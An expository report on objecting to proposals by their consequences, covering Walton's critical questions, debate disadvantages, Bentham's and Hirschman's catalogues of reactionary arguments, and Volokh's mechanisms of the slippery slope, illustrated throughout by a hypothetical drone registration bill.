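# Arguing Against a Proposal from Its Consequences

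## What it means to object to a proposal by its consequences

An objection from consequences is an argument that people should reject a proposal because adopting it would bring about something bad. A doctor who tells a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure is making one, as is a senator who votes against a tax on the ground that employers will leave the state. In this report, A stands for the proposal and Z for the feared outcome, which the critic says A leads to. When several steps lie between A and Z, they form a chain, and each step is a link.

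The form is old and very common. Aristotle noticed in the *Rhetoric* that both sides of a dispute can use it. One side can argue that people should avoid education because it makes them envied, and the other that they should seek it because it makes them wise. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who spent decades cataloguing everyday arguments, quotes the passage in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009), and the salt example is his too. In *A Classification System for Argumentation Schemes*, he and Fabrizio Macagno report a count Feng and Hirst made in a database of about 660 arguments from newspapers, court cases and similar sources. Argument from consequences was among the five most common kinds, which together made up 61 percent of occurrences.

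In an imaginary case, a state legislature is debating a bill that would require drone owners to register their drones with a name, an address, a serial number and a small fee. The sponsors want the police to be able to trace drones that stray over airports. One critic says the paperwork will reduce hobby flying. Another says a registry will make a later ban cheaper to enforce, since officials will already know who owns what. A third says registration will lead to a police state. All three are objections from consequences and have the same form, so their form can't be what makes one better than another.

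### Walton's scheme and its three questions

Walton boils the argument down to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that if A comes about, bad consequences will plausibly occur. The conclusion is that A should not come about. Walton calls a pattern like this an argumentation scheme, meaning a stock form of reasoning whose conclusion stands only provisionally, until somebody raises a good enough doubt. Each scheme has its own critical questions, the standard questions that test an argument of that type. For this scheme there are three:

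1. How probable or plausible is it that the consequences will occur?
2. What evidence, if any, supports the claim that they will occur if A comes about?
3. Are there consequences of the opposite value that people ought to take into account?

Walton thinks of these as moves in a conversation. A critic who cites a bad consequence has given a reason that counts until someone challenges it. Once a supporter of the bill asks one of the questions, the critic has to answer it adequately or the argument falls into doubt. A supporter might ask the paperwork critic how many hobbyists will give up over a form and a fee, and whether there are figures from anywhere that already has a register. The supporter might add that a register would also help the police return lost drones to their owners.

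Most of the testing happens in the questions, because the premise alone is easy to satisfy. The version that Walton and Macagno print is even weaker, since it requires only that bad consequences "might" occur. Almost any proposal might have bad consequences, so if the premise were enough, a critic could object to every bill and also to its repeal.

Christoph Lumer, a philosopher at the University of Siena, raises a deeper problem in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (2022). He complains that Walton collected patterns from everyday practice without first working out what an argument is supposed to achieve. For Lumer, a good argument has to show that its conclusion is true, or at least probably true or close to the truth, and most of Walton's schemes leave out a premise they would need to show this. The complaint has some force against arguments from consequences.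 Nothing follows about whether to do A from the fact that it has a bad consequence, since nearly everything worth doing has one. The missing premise would have to be something like "and this is worse than what we gain, and worse than what would happen otherwise." Walton's third question covers the gains, but none of his questions covers what would happen otherwise. The best source on that is competitive debate in schools and colleges.

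### The four parts of a debater's "disadvantage"

In competitive policy debate, one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. The attackers' standard argument is the disadvantage, an objection from consequences with named parts. *Introducing Policy Debate*, a guide for beginners, divides it into a current fact about the world (uniqueness), the way the plan would change that fact (link), and the disastrous result (impact). Some disadvantages also have an extra step between the change and the disaster (internal link). Debaters thus reserve the word "link" for the step that connects the plan to the chain, while in ordinary use any step in the chain is a link.

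The chains can be long and far-fetched. DebateUS's *1NC — Disadvantages*, a lesson for competitors, illustrates the parts with a plan for more development in the Arctic. The development could crowd out China (link), the loss of prestige could lead China to attack Taiwan (internal link), and the war could go nuclear (impact).

The ban objection to the drone bill divides up in the same way:

- **Uniqueness:** the state has no list of drone owners today, so a ban would be expensive to enforce.
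- **Link:** the bill creates the list.
- **Internal link:** with a list, the police can write to owners instead of searching for them, and a legislature that can enforce a ban cheaply is readier to pass one.
- **Impact:** law-abiding hobbyists lose their drones.

Laid out this way, the critic's original objection is missing a step. The critic said only that a ban would become cheaper to enforce, but a ban harms nobody until somebody enacts it. The critic also needs the second half of the internal link, about the legislature's readiness, which is much harder to support than the half about postage.

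The paperwork objection is vulnerable because it doesn't explain why less hobby flying would be bad. CEDA's *Debate 101 Impacts*, from an American college debate association, warns that a team that never explains why its result is bad lets its opponents argue that the result is good. Opponents could do that here, since many people who live next to a park would like less hobby flying.

Walton's questions do not cover uniqueness. Uniqueness depends on the baseline, which is what would happen if nobody adopted the proposal. Suppose a national register already holds the same names and addresses. A critic may then have excellent evidence that a ban will be cheap to enforce after the state bill passes, but it would have been cheap to enforce without the bill too. Only the added risk counts against the bill. This is the probability of Z if the legislature adopts A minus the probability of Z if it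 does not. If a ban has a 10 percent chance without the bill and a 15 percent chance with it, the critic can attribute only five percentage points to the bill.

Debaters have standard replies to a disadvantage. *The Code of the Debater*, a textbook, illustrates them with a plan for the federal government to repair bridges before they fail. Critics say that the repairs will use up money and force welfare cuts. The plan's defenders can answer that welfare cuts are already happening, so the disadvantage is not unique. They can say that the government has plenty of money and will cut welfare only if it has no choice, so the plan is too small to force cuts (there is no "brink"). They can say that politicians who care about poverty will stop the cuts, or that cuts would be good because people would move into work. Or they can accept that the repairs would lead to harmful cuts and argue that a collapsing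 transport system is worse. A supporter of the drone bill can make a version of each reply. The "no brink" reply is probably the most useful against the police-state critic, because even if registers do push a state toward tyranny, adding one for drones would make little difference.

Another reply in the same textbook is that an objection may apply equally to the critic's own alternative. If the critic wants a national register instead of a state one, the ban objection applies to both, so it gives no reason to choose between them. Critics ought to say which baseline their prediction uses, since it is not always "do nothing."

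Debate also has a rule for ties, called presumption. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate 101*, presumption normally favors the side defending the present system at the start, and the side proposing change has to show that there is a problem, that the plan can solve it, and that the plan brings no worse problem with it. The proposer therefore carries the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons first and to lose the point if none are given. A legislature has no judge to settle a tie, and Walton remarks that deliberation, in which people work out together what to do, seems to have no such overall burden of proof. Anyone who makes a particular claim should still support it, including the sponsor who says that the register will make airports safer and the critic who says that it will end hobby flying.

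### Possible, plausible and probable

Walton's first question groups probability with plausibility. The two are worth separating because people who argue about consequences often shift from one to the other.

An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out. The police state is possible in this sense, because no fact about legislatures or drones rules out registration leading to one. But the mere possibility of an outcome gives us very little reason to expect it.

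An outcome is plausible if it is possible and someone has stated a mechanism for it that fits what is known. Calling it plausible does not assign it a probability. For example, it is plausible that a registry would make a ban cheaper to enforce, because it would give officials a list of names and addresses.

An outcome is probable if the evidence makes it more likely than not. It is probable that at least a few owners will give up flying when they face a form and a fee, because a new burden nearly always puts somebody off. The claim that half of them will give up would need its own evidence.

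Even people who are trying to be careful can confuse a plausible consequence with a likely one. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) reproduces three predictions that the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford arranged from least to most convincing. They say few would agree that if a country allows gay marriage, people will want to marry their pets. They find it somewhat more plausible that legalizing voluntary euthanasia will lead to more medical murders, and extremely likely that Britain will end up with compulsory identity cards if it accepts voluntary ones. But their reason for the last prediction is that the cards might turn out to be an effective security measure and so come to seem necessary. This makes compulsory cards plausible, because it describes how they could come about if voluntary ones worked. Showing that they are extremely likely would take more evidence,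 such as a record of what other countries did after they began with voluntary cards.

### Arguments that people confuse with it

Rejecting a belief because its truth would be unwelcome is a fallacy that logicians call *argumentum ad consequentiam*. A hobbyist commits it by saying, "Drones are no danger to aircraft, because if they were, we would all have to register." The burden of registering has no bearing on whether drones are dangerous. Walton takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, the argument that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War because to question this would comfort the nation's enemies. Walton points out that this premise is a reason not to voice the doubt in public, at least in wartime, but no reason to think the doubt mistaken. The fallacy works because the two conclusions are easy to mix up.

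People recognize the mistake of judging a factual claim by its consequences when it is made openly. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, asked 31 adults who had never studied argumentation to rate the last remark in each of 35 short invented dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In an open case, the speaker argued that the sun will probably never stop working, since otherwise life on earth would become impossible. In a disguised case, the speaker said that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, since seeing it that way would give men an advantage in job applications. Those words can be read as a statement of fact or as advice about how to talk. The open fallacies averaged 2.10 and the disguised ones 3.13, while sound arguments from the consequences of an action averaged 5.58. With 31 raters, the exact figures do not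 deserve much weight, but the large gap between 5.58 and 2.10 suggests that ordinary people accept arguments from consequences when the question is what to do.

**Reducing a claim to absurdity.** In a *reductio ad absurdum* one assumes a claim and shows that something untenable follows. In the strictest form, what follows is a self-contradiction (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reductio ad Absurdum*), as in the classic proof that the square root of two is irrational. Henrike Jansen's *Refuting a Standpoint by Appealing to Its Outcomes* (2007) distinguishes drawing out what a claim logically implies, as in a reductio, from predicting what an action will cause, as in an objection from consequences. Suppose the drone bill defines a drone as "any unpiloted object that flies." A critic can point out that on this definition a child's paper airplane needs a serial number. The critic's point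 is that the definition is wrong as written, which holds even if nobody would ever enforce it.

Jansen offers some clues for telling a reductio from an objection from consequences. A reductio that turns on cause and effect supports a conclusion about facts, its consequence is false, and the speaker believes its starting assumption is untrue. An objection from consequences supports a conclusion about what to do or how good something is, its consequence is undesirable, and its starting assumption could really happen. She concedes that these clues don't work when the reductio proceeds by counterexample or analogy, because it can then also end in advice. The paper-airplane argument is a reductio of this kind, so one has to go back to asking whether the critic is interpreting the bill or predicting its effects.

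Confusing the two arguments is a serious mistake because absurdity has opposite effects in them. In a reductio, the more absurd the result, the better the refutation. In a prediction, an absurd result counts against the critic because the listener finds it hard to believe. Someone who says that drone registration will end in a police state may think that the awfulness of this outcome refutes the proposal, as an absurd result would in a reductio. But the bill does not logically imply a police state. The critic has made a forecast, and the listener will ask how likely it is.

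A slippery slope argument is an objection that a mild first step will make later, worse steps more likely. Every slippery slope argument is therefore an objection from consequences, but many objections from consequences involve no slope. Corner and colleagues give a pair of examples, which Walton repeats. Opposing legal cannabis because more people will get lung disease is a plain objection from consequences. Opposing it because it will soften attitudes to harder drugs until heroin becomes legal too is a slippery slope argument.

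Scholars disagree about how much more the definition should include. Walton's scheme has six premises. Someone is considering a first step; that step leads to others in sequence; the sequence includes a gray zone without sharp edges; the person can still stop up to some point in that zone; the person cannot stop after that point; and the sequence ends in catastrophe. His model case is heroin addiction, which fits the scheme very well. The law professor Eugene Volokh requires only that one decision materially raise the probability that other people will later make a decision the critic opposes. The ban objection is a slippery slope under Volokh's definition if the critic includes the legislature's growing readiness, but probably not under Walton's, because the legislators can vote no at any time. *Where do slippery slopes live* (Stancu, 2026) found no agreed definition.

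Calling an objection a slippery slope argument can put the critic on the defensive, because many people have learned that slippery slopes are fallacies. Volokh observed that when someone says "I oppose gun registration because it might lead to gun prohibition," the usual reaction is to call it a slippery slope argument. Walton adds that students tend to apply the name to any argument from bad consequences. A critic who has predicted only that a form and a fee will discourage people should not have to defend a prediction of a police state.

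### Objections to weigh and objections that defeat

Even if a bill would have the consequence its opponents predict, that consequence may or may not defeat the case for the bill. Isabela Fairclough, a linguist at the University of Central Lancashire, distinguishes these two possibilities in *“Conductive” Argumentation in the UK Fracking Debate* (2017). She calls a reason against a proposal a counterconsideration if the reasons in favor can outweigh it, and a critical objection if nothing in favor can. Having to get up very early for a cheap flight is a counterconsideration to a traveler who thinks the saving is worth it, and a critical objection to one who won't get up at that hour however cheap the flight is.

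Fairclough argues that people should first check each proposal for unacceptable consequences and reject any that has one, and only then weigh the pros and cons of those that remain. On this account, weighing a critical objection against the benefits is a mistake, something like asking how much money would make up for breaking the law.

Her main case is a June 2015 decision in Lancashire, England. The drilling company Cuadrilla had applied to explore for shale gas by hydraulic fracturing. The county's planning officers recommended approval. They granted that drilling would bring noise, traffic, dust and some loss of farmland, but said that these effects would be temporary and that permit conditions could reduce them. After several days of hearings, the councillors rejected the applications because they found the effects unacceptable. Both sides expected noise, but they disagreed about what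 kind of reason it gave against the proposal.

Fairclough also separates effects that are certain if the project goes ahead, such as the sight of a drilling rig, from risks, which may never materialize. A risk of something unacceptable does not always defeat a proposal, because people can sometimes manage it. In an earlier paper, *A Dialectical Profile for the Evaluation of Practical Arguments* (2014), she suggests asking whether there is a Plan B, some way to insure against the loss or switch course if things go badly. A police state would certainly be a critical objection if it were sure to follow. If it is only a risk, a supporter could reply that the legislature could have the register expire after five years, or forbid the police to use it for anything except tracing stray drones. The paperwork is a counterconsideration for almost everyone. The ban is harder to classify, and a legislator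 and a devoted hobbyist could reasonably classify it differently.

The distinction between undesirable and unacceptable consequences describes how people argue better than it settles who is right. Fairclough lets the people deciding say where the undesirable becomes unacceptable, so a critic can turn any dislike into an overriding objection by refusing to trade it off. The baseline is a problem here too, because doing nothing can also have an unacceptable consequence. For example, leaving drones unregistered might one day bring down an airliner. Fairclough acknowledges in a footnote that when every option is unacceptable, people may have to weigh them to find the least bad. For laws about serious dangers, that may be the normal situation.

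There are four main views on how good the prediction has to be for the objection to succeed. Many logic textbooks teach that it is usually a fallacy to argue that a small step will lead through a long chain of events to disaster. Volokh and others who study how one law leads to another hold that such an argument can be sound if the critic shows how each decision changes the next. On a view from decision theory, the strength of an objection depends entirely on how probable the outcome is and how bad it would be. Defenders of precaution reply that when the stakes are high enough, a plausible disaster is sufficient reason to hold back, even if nobody can estimate its probability.

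## The view that long chains of consequence are usually fallacious

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, spent years collecting bad arguments, many of them from debates in Parliament. According to the philosopher Peter Singer (2015), Bentham wanted to expose the arguments used to block reforms such as the abolition of "rotten boroughs", districts with so few voters that a local lord could in effect choose the member. By 1811 he had sorted his collection into nearly fifty types. A friend edited the manuscripts and published them in 1824, grouping several of the types under "fallacies of danger".

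In *The Book of Fallacies*, Bentham defines a fallacy as any argument that is meant to deceive or probably will. In what he calls the hobgoblin argument, a speaker opposes a bill by crying "Innovation!" and hinting that anarchy will follow. Bentham compares the speaker to a servant who is too lazy to mind a child and frightens it by shouting "Here it comes!" The child is more scared because the servant never says what "it" is. Bentham replies that every old institution was once new, so condemning a bill for its novelty means condemning everything else too, including the House of Commons.

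Bentham accepts that change does harm. Even a good law takes work to draft, and it may take money or power from people who want to keep them. He counts a specific loss of that kind as a relevant reason, not a fallacy. He thinks people fall back on the general cry when the particular loss they have in mind would turn out, on inquiry, not to justify their objection. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to the paperwork objection to the drone bill, because the critic has said who will lose what. It does apply to the police-state critic, who has named a hobgoblin but none of the steps by which it would arrive.

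He sets a stiffer test for a critic who says that a harmless bill is cover for a harmful one. Such a critic has to prove four things:

1. Somebody really intends the harmful measure.
2. It will be carried into effect.
3. It will turn out to be bad.
4. It would not be carried into effect without the present bill.

The last requirement, which concerns what would happen without the bill, is awkward for the critic who predicts a drone ban, since a legislature that wanted a ban badly enough could set up a register at the same time. But Bentham asks for too much when he requires proof that the harmful measure will pass, because a critic who shows only that registration makes a ban somewhat more likely still has a reason to oppose the bill.

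### Hirschman's three theses

Bentham drew mainly on one country's politics in his own time. The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to reform, starting with the French Revolution, and found that critics kept making the same few predictions. He set them out in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and then in a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). To explain the pattern, he argues at the start of the lecture that critics of a popular reform rarely dare to attack its goal, and instead endorse the goal and argue that the reform will defeat it.

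**Perversity** is the claim that a reform will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. Critics of the English Poor Laws, which gave relief to the destitute, said that relief rewarded idleness and so created poverty. Their view prevailed in 1834, when Parliament made the workhouse the only form of relief. The authorities kept workhouses harsh to deter people, separating families and making inmates wear special clothes. Hirschman thinks the cruelty of the new system discredited the prediction for a long time. It reappeared in the United States, where Charles Murray wrote in 1984 that Americans had "tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

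**Futility** is the claim that a reform will leave the underlying situation unchanged. For example, according to a review of the book in the conservative magazine Chronicles, the Italian social theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that universal suffrage would only strengthen the old upper classes' hold on power. A critic of the drone bill who says that reckless flyers will never register makes the same sort of objection. If the critic is right, the bill loses its benefits but does no added harm, so the objection is a reason to reject the bill only if the bill also has some drawback, even if that is only the fee.

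**Jeopardy** is the claim that a reform will endanger an earlier achievement. Nineteenth-century opponents of extending the vote said that democracy would destroy liberty. Britain extended the vote in 1867, again in 1884, and by stages to nearly all adults by 1928. Opponents in 1867 who predicted that one extension would lead to others were right, but democracy did not destroy liberty there.

Hirschman argues that perverse effects are rarer than critics claim. Some unintended consequences are welcome, and a side effect that works against a reform usually cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless enough to cause accidents, but they are unlikely to raise the total number of deaths. Governments also tend to make policy in small steps, which gives them a chance to notice a perverse effect and correct it.

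Hirschman had checked one case himself, a 1936 land reform in Colombia. Most local accounts said that it had backfired because landowners responded by evicting the tenants it was supposed to turn into owners. He went through the historical record and concluded that the law had various useful results, and that commentators on both left and right had repeated the story by reflex.

This is good evidence that people raise these objections too readily, but weaker evidence that the objections are usually wrong. Hirschman says he is not disputing the substance of the arguments against welfare. A critic could use a stock argument and be right, as Edmund Burke was when he predicted in 1790, before the Terror and Napoleon, that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy and military violence. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a paper on the same three theses, concludes that evidence sometimes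 supports them but that they are often speculation.

Hirschman also criticized his own side, finding that reformers made exaggerated predictions that matched those of their opponents. Reformers counter the warning that a reform will wreck an earlier achievement by warning of imminent danger if the country does nothing, or by promising that old and new reforms will always strengthen each other. They counter the claim that deep social laws make change futile by saying that history is on the side of change, so resistance is futile. When critics warn that change will make things worse, reformers can argue from what an essay on the blog Waggish calls the "desperate predicament", in which things are already so bad that people needn't worry about making them worse. Imminent danger and the desperate predicament are claims about the baseline, and a reformer who makes them needs the same evidence as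 a critic. A sponsor who says that an unregistered drone will soon bring down an airliner has to support that prediction, just as a critic who predicts a police state does.

### Adopting A and refusing Z

A supporter of the drone bill can tell a critic who fears a ban that if registration is good and a ban is bad, the legislature should pass the registration bill now and vote the ban down when somebody proposes it. This line-drawing reply seems at first to answer every argument whose chain of consequences passes through a later decision.

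Bentham fiercely attacks such arguments as the "fallacy of distrust". He argues that rejecting a good measure because another measure is bad would be absurd even if both were up for debate on the same day. The distrustful critic rejects a good measure because of a bad one that nobody has yet proposed, which Bentham compares to punishing one man because another may someday commit a crime. He adds that the argument insults legislators, since it assumes that if they pass one good bill, they will then pass anything its sponsor proposes.

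The Cambridge classicist F. M. Cornford made fun of the same habit in 1908. *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*, a page of reader's notes on Hirschman's book, quotes Cornford's definitions, including the "Principle of the Wedge", under which people should not act justly now in case others come to expect them to act still more justly later.

A law can draw a clear line even when each step differs little from the one before, though critics sometimes answer that there is no place to draw it. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* (Lister, 2006) repeats an example from the law professor Frederick Schauer about the size of juries. Requiring six jurors instead of five is somewhat arbitrary, but once the law says six, everyone knows where the line is, and there is no reason to expect it to slide. A drone register could likewise start at 250 grams, and the rule would be clear even if someone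 complained about a drone that weighs 251.

The trouble with the line-drawing reply is that someone else may be drawing the line. Bentham observes that the bad measure would have to be carried by either present legislators or future ones, but he discusses only the present ones. A legislator who is sure of voting against a ban in ten years may not be in office then. Volokh's answer to the reply starts from the fact that those who decide later may not share one's views.

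The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier asked what was wrong with these arguments in a 1982 paper, and her later *The Famous, or Infamous, Slippery Slope* traces the problem to their use of precedent. Reasoning from one case to a similar one is normally respectable. But a critic who says that assisted suicide is acceptable in itself and will lead to murder, which isn't, has already granted that the two differ in a way that matters. The critic is then predicting that other people will overlook the difference. That is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence, and Govier says that in most slippery slope arguments the critic offers none.

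She accepts that such evidence can exist. One of her examples is the doctrine that a country may go to war to defend itself before it is attacked. She finds it fairly credible that if one state claims this right, others will too, because international law depends so heavily on what states do. She has written a logic textbook, yet she concedes that the argument is not a fallacy if a critic can describe a plausible mechanism, though it is then only one consideration to weigh against the benefits.

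In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch argues that people should not use slippery slope arguments at all. His reason is that these arguments depend on people being bad at making distinctions and sticking to them. Separating good slippery slope arguments from bad ones also takes a distinction, and people will be bad at that one too, so if they allow themselves the good arguments, they will end up accepting the bad ones.

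This argument is clever, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that slippery slopes are everywhere. But it needs the same support as any other slippery slope argument. People draw some distinctions very well, and Enoch's argument works only if they are bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. The experiments by Corner and colleagues that Stancu cites, in which people rated slopes with likelier outcomes as stronger, suggest that they have some ability to do this. And if Enoch's argument is sound, then at least one slippery slope argument is sound. It could still be wise to give them all up as a policy, just as some people who could drink moderately decide not to drink.

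### Who has to prove each link

On this view, the critic has the burden of proof for every link, because the chain fails if any link does. Suppose there are five links between registration and the police state, each with an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that the whole chain holds is about 33 percent. A critic who has argued well for four of the links may have said nothing about the one that will fail, while the supporter needs to find only one weak link.

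There is also a practical reason to put the burden of proof on a bill's opponents, since nobody can show that a bill will not be followed by something bad. If supporters had to show it, Bentham says, no measure could ever pass, and the same reasoning would condemn all the laws already in force.

The rule disadvantages critics who warn of a danger that is real but hard to document. Evidence for a late link often doesn't exist until people have taken the earlier steps. Lister repeats Volokh's example of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination in the United States. When critics claimed in the 1970s that it would lead to gay marriage, people dismissed the claim as a scare tactic. The amendment failed, but courts in Hawaii, Alaska and Massachusetts later accepted the argument that restricting marriage to opposite-sex couples was sex discrimination under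 similar clauses in state constitutions. People who welcome gay marriage will see no harm in this, but the forecast deserved a better hearing than it got. Critics in 1972 could not have cited those rulings as evidence, because the courts had not yet made them.

Another difficulty is that the critic may need to know what other people intend. Bentham's first requirement is proof that somebody has the harmful design, and anyone who has one may prefer to keep quiet about it. So a failure to meet the burden of proof can mean that the danger is imaginary, or only that somebody else has the evidence. A rule about the burden of proof can't make an undocumented danger less likely, and logic textbooks that classify the argument as a fallacy make it easy to mistake "unproved" for "false".

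"On Slippery Slopes," an article in the journal *Philosophy*, complains more bluntly that the textbooks condemn slippery slope arguments while using them themselves. Bentham is open to a similar charge. He attacks officials who claim that to criticize them is to attack government itself, and he warns that if people accept this maxim, all abuses, present and future, will continue without remedy. That is a very large disaster to predict from one bad maxim. He could reply that he is only drawing out what the maxim implies, as in a *reductio*, but the passage reads more like a warning.

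### Making the argument fairly

Andrew Lister, a political theorist at Queen's University in Canada, looks for a middle position. His example is the claim that same-sex marriage will lead to legal polygamy. He finds some reason to think that same-sex marriage makes legal polygamy more likely, but he does not think it inevitable. He would support same-sex marriage even if he knew that polygamy would follow. He asks whether people should use this kind of reasoning at all.

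Lister's main worry is what happens when everybody reasons this way. People will sometimes be wrong about which slopes are slippery, and the public may then lose a sensible intermediate policy for nothing. People who reason this way will also have fewer allies. Lister imagines Abbie, who favors same-sex marriage and opposes polygamy, and Bill, who favors both. They would ordinarily vote together on same-sex marriage and against each other on polygamy. Once Abbie believes that same-sex marriage leads to polygamy, she opposes Bill on both. For the same reason, Lister is wary of opposing a measure because a group one fears is backing it, a rule of thumb that Volokh describes and that Bentham would have called the fallacy of distrust.

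Lister proposes a general norm against slippery slope arguments, similar to the norm in favor of voting, under which people also set aside what their single act will achieve. A critic may break the norm if three conditions are met. There must be a plausible account of how A would lead to Z. The harm of Z, together with the increase in its probability, must outweigh the value of A by enough to justify breaking the norm. And there must be good reason to think that only rejecting A will remove the danger.

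The last condition is the most useful because it makes both sides discuss safeguards. A critic who fears a drone ban has to consider whether an expiry date on the register would deal with the problem, and a sponsor who refuses an expiry date has to explain why. Lister suggests that people could also package policies so that neither side appears to have won outright, or make the case for the distinction in public, as he thinks supporters of same-sex marriage can. But the condition is hard to meet, because a critic can hardly rule out every possible safeguard, and one that looks sound on the day of the vote may be removed in a later session. It would be fairer to ask the critic to answer only the safeguards that somebody has proposed.

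Whether any of this applies to a given argument depends on how one defines a slippery slope. Stancu describes one camp that separates "logical" slopes, about what accepting A commits people to, from "empirical" ones, about what A will cause, and allows for hybrids of the two. Martin Hinton accepts only the logical kind and treats the rest as ordinary arguments from consequences. Stancu also reads Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman as requiring the slope to drop abruptly to catastrophe. Yet in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* they say only that one justified decision makes the next more likely, and they expressly deny that the next is inevitable. Because almost nothing in politics is inevitable, almost every slippery slope argument is bad if the definition includes inevitability, but many may be good under the weaker definition. Hugh LaFollette complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that people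 who use these arguments can switch from one formulation to another when somebody objects.

Stancu proposes that the fallacy lies in presenting a prediction of disaster, with no further reason, as grounds for rejecting a step. He borrows this from pragma-dialectics, which treats arguments as moves in a discussion with rules. The proposal fits most of what Bentham and Govier object to, but under it the length of a chain doesn't make an argument fallacious. A critic who says only "registration means a police state" commits the fallacy in a single step, while one who lays out five links and gives evidence for each does not, even if the predicted disaster remains unlikely.

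## The view that a critic must show how one decision changes the next

A critic who accepts the burden of proof for every link still needs to know what the evidence should show. Frederick Schauer gave part of the answer in a 1985 article that tried to separate slippery slope arguments from similar arguments. He called the step under debate the "instant case" and the feared outcome the "danger case." According to Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, Schauer's critic grants that the instant case is acceptable in itself and objects only because it makes the danger case more likely. In the drone debate, registration is the instant case and the ban is the danger case.

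This definition leaves out the critic who thinks registration itself insults honest hobbyists, because that objection doesn't depend on a forecast. It also leaves out the critic who says the reason behind a bill is too broad. In Schauer's example, a government stops a publisher from printing plans for a hydrogen bomb because they might endanger the public. The same reason would let the government suppress an article about the dangers of seat belts, so it is too broad even if nobody ever suppresses the article.

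Mayo tightens the definition in two ways. The danger case has to be a decision, so a warning that drunk driving leads to accidents doesn't count, since nobody decides to have an accident. The argument also has to include intermediate cases. A woman who returns to a husband who has repeatedly assaulted her risks another assault, but Mayo calls that a cliff rather than a slope. Volokh's looser definition doesn't require intermediate cases, because it covers sudden changes as well as gradual ones.

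### Who will draw the line

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, answers the line-drawing reply by saying that "there's a different 'we' involved." A voter who likes registration and dislikes bans has only one vote, now and later. Other voters may see no important difference between the two policies, or may see it and want the ban anyway. Volokh therefore thinks it is more useful to ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line between A and Z than whether somebody could. People who fail to draw it can decide the outcome without being a majority if they hold the swing vote.

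Volokh grants the skeptics that if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and ranked policies in an orderly way, a ban that was unpopular before registration would be just as unpopular after it. He thinks this is often a sensible first approximation. A critic who predicts a slide has to say where the approximation fails and how passing A would change what other people do about Z.

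### A vote that slides without anyone changing their mind

Suppose that a state's voters rank the three drone policies like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No law | Ban | Registration |
| 30% | Registration | No law | Ban |
| 40% | Ban | Registration | No law |

The legislature first chooses between registration and no law. Registration wins by 70 to 30, because everyone but the no-law voters prefers it. A few years later, somebody proposes a ban. The no-law voters prefer a ban to registration, so they side with the ban voters, and the ban also wins by 70 to 30. Yet in a vote between a ban and no law, no law would have won by 60 to 40. The state ends up with a ban that most voters would have rejected at the start, even though none of them has changed their opinion.

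The registration voters do worst, because voting for their first choice left them with their last. If they had voted against registration, it would have failed by 60 to 40 and they would have kept their second choice.

The no-law voters have the odd preferences, because they like both extremes better than the middle. They might reason that reckless flyers will ignore a register, so if the state insists on acting, it should ban flying altogether. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked. If these voters ranked registration second instead, only 40 percent would prefer a ban to registration, and the slide would stop there. The forecast depends on the second choices of 30 percent of the voters, which a pollster could ask about.

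But the 60 percent who prefer no law to a ban could then repeal the ban, after which registration would win again, and so on forever. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes on pairs of options form a cycle. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman point out that the cycle may stop because reversing a policy is often expensive. Owners may already have handed in their drones, and the shops may have closed. A critic who relies on the example ought to say what would keep the ban in place. A general bias toward the status quo may not be enough, since Volokh usually assumes that changing a law takes 55 percent of the vote, and the 60 percent who prefer no law would exceed that.

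Rizzo and Whitman's own example is more extreme. A country votes for more generous welfare by 51 to 49, and then for tighter immigration rules to go with it, again by 51 to 49. Given the preferences they assume, 98 percent of voters prefer the original situation to the final one. No real country is likely to have such preferences, but the example shows how little support an outcome needs when voters reach it in two steps.

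### Volokh's mechanisms

The voting example shows that a slide is possible. Volokh describes several mechanisms to explain why real voters might have the preferences in that example, or might come to want Z for some other reason. His main illustration is the claim that gun registration leads to gun confiscation.

**Easier enforcement.** If the government doesn't know who owns guns, confiscating them means searching every home, relying on informers, or accepting that many people will keep theirs. With a register, the police need only visit the registered owners who have not surrendered their weapons. Registration may also reduce a legal obstacle. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a general search of every house, but a registration record might persuade a magistrate to issue a warrant for one house. Registration can therefore increase support for a ban without making anybody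 think worse of guns, because some voters who always liked the idea now find it practical enough to support.

Volokh illustrates this with invented numbers for a plan to mount police cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of the public wants no cameras, 20 percent wants cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent wants the full system. Thirty percent of those who want cameras think they are too expensive. If the police propose the full system at once, it gets 42 percent of the vote and fails, but the limited version gets 56 percent and passes. Once the cameras are up, the upgrade costs nothing extra in his example, and 60 percent vote for it. A government can also gain experience by running a small program, and voters who doubted that it could run a large one may then trust it.

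**Enforcement need.** Some people who oppose a law would still rather see it enforced than ignored. Volokh imagines a place where marijuana is legal and a change in the law needs 55 percent of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get 50 percent and fail, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60 percent and passes. Once the light ban is in place, strict enforcement passes with 60 percent, because it gains the fifth of voters who opposed any ban but think that unenforced laws breed contempt for all laws. To use this mechanism, a drone critic would have to say how many owners would ignore the register and what the police would ask for next.

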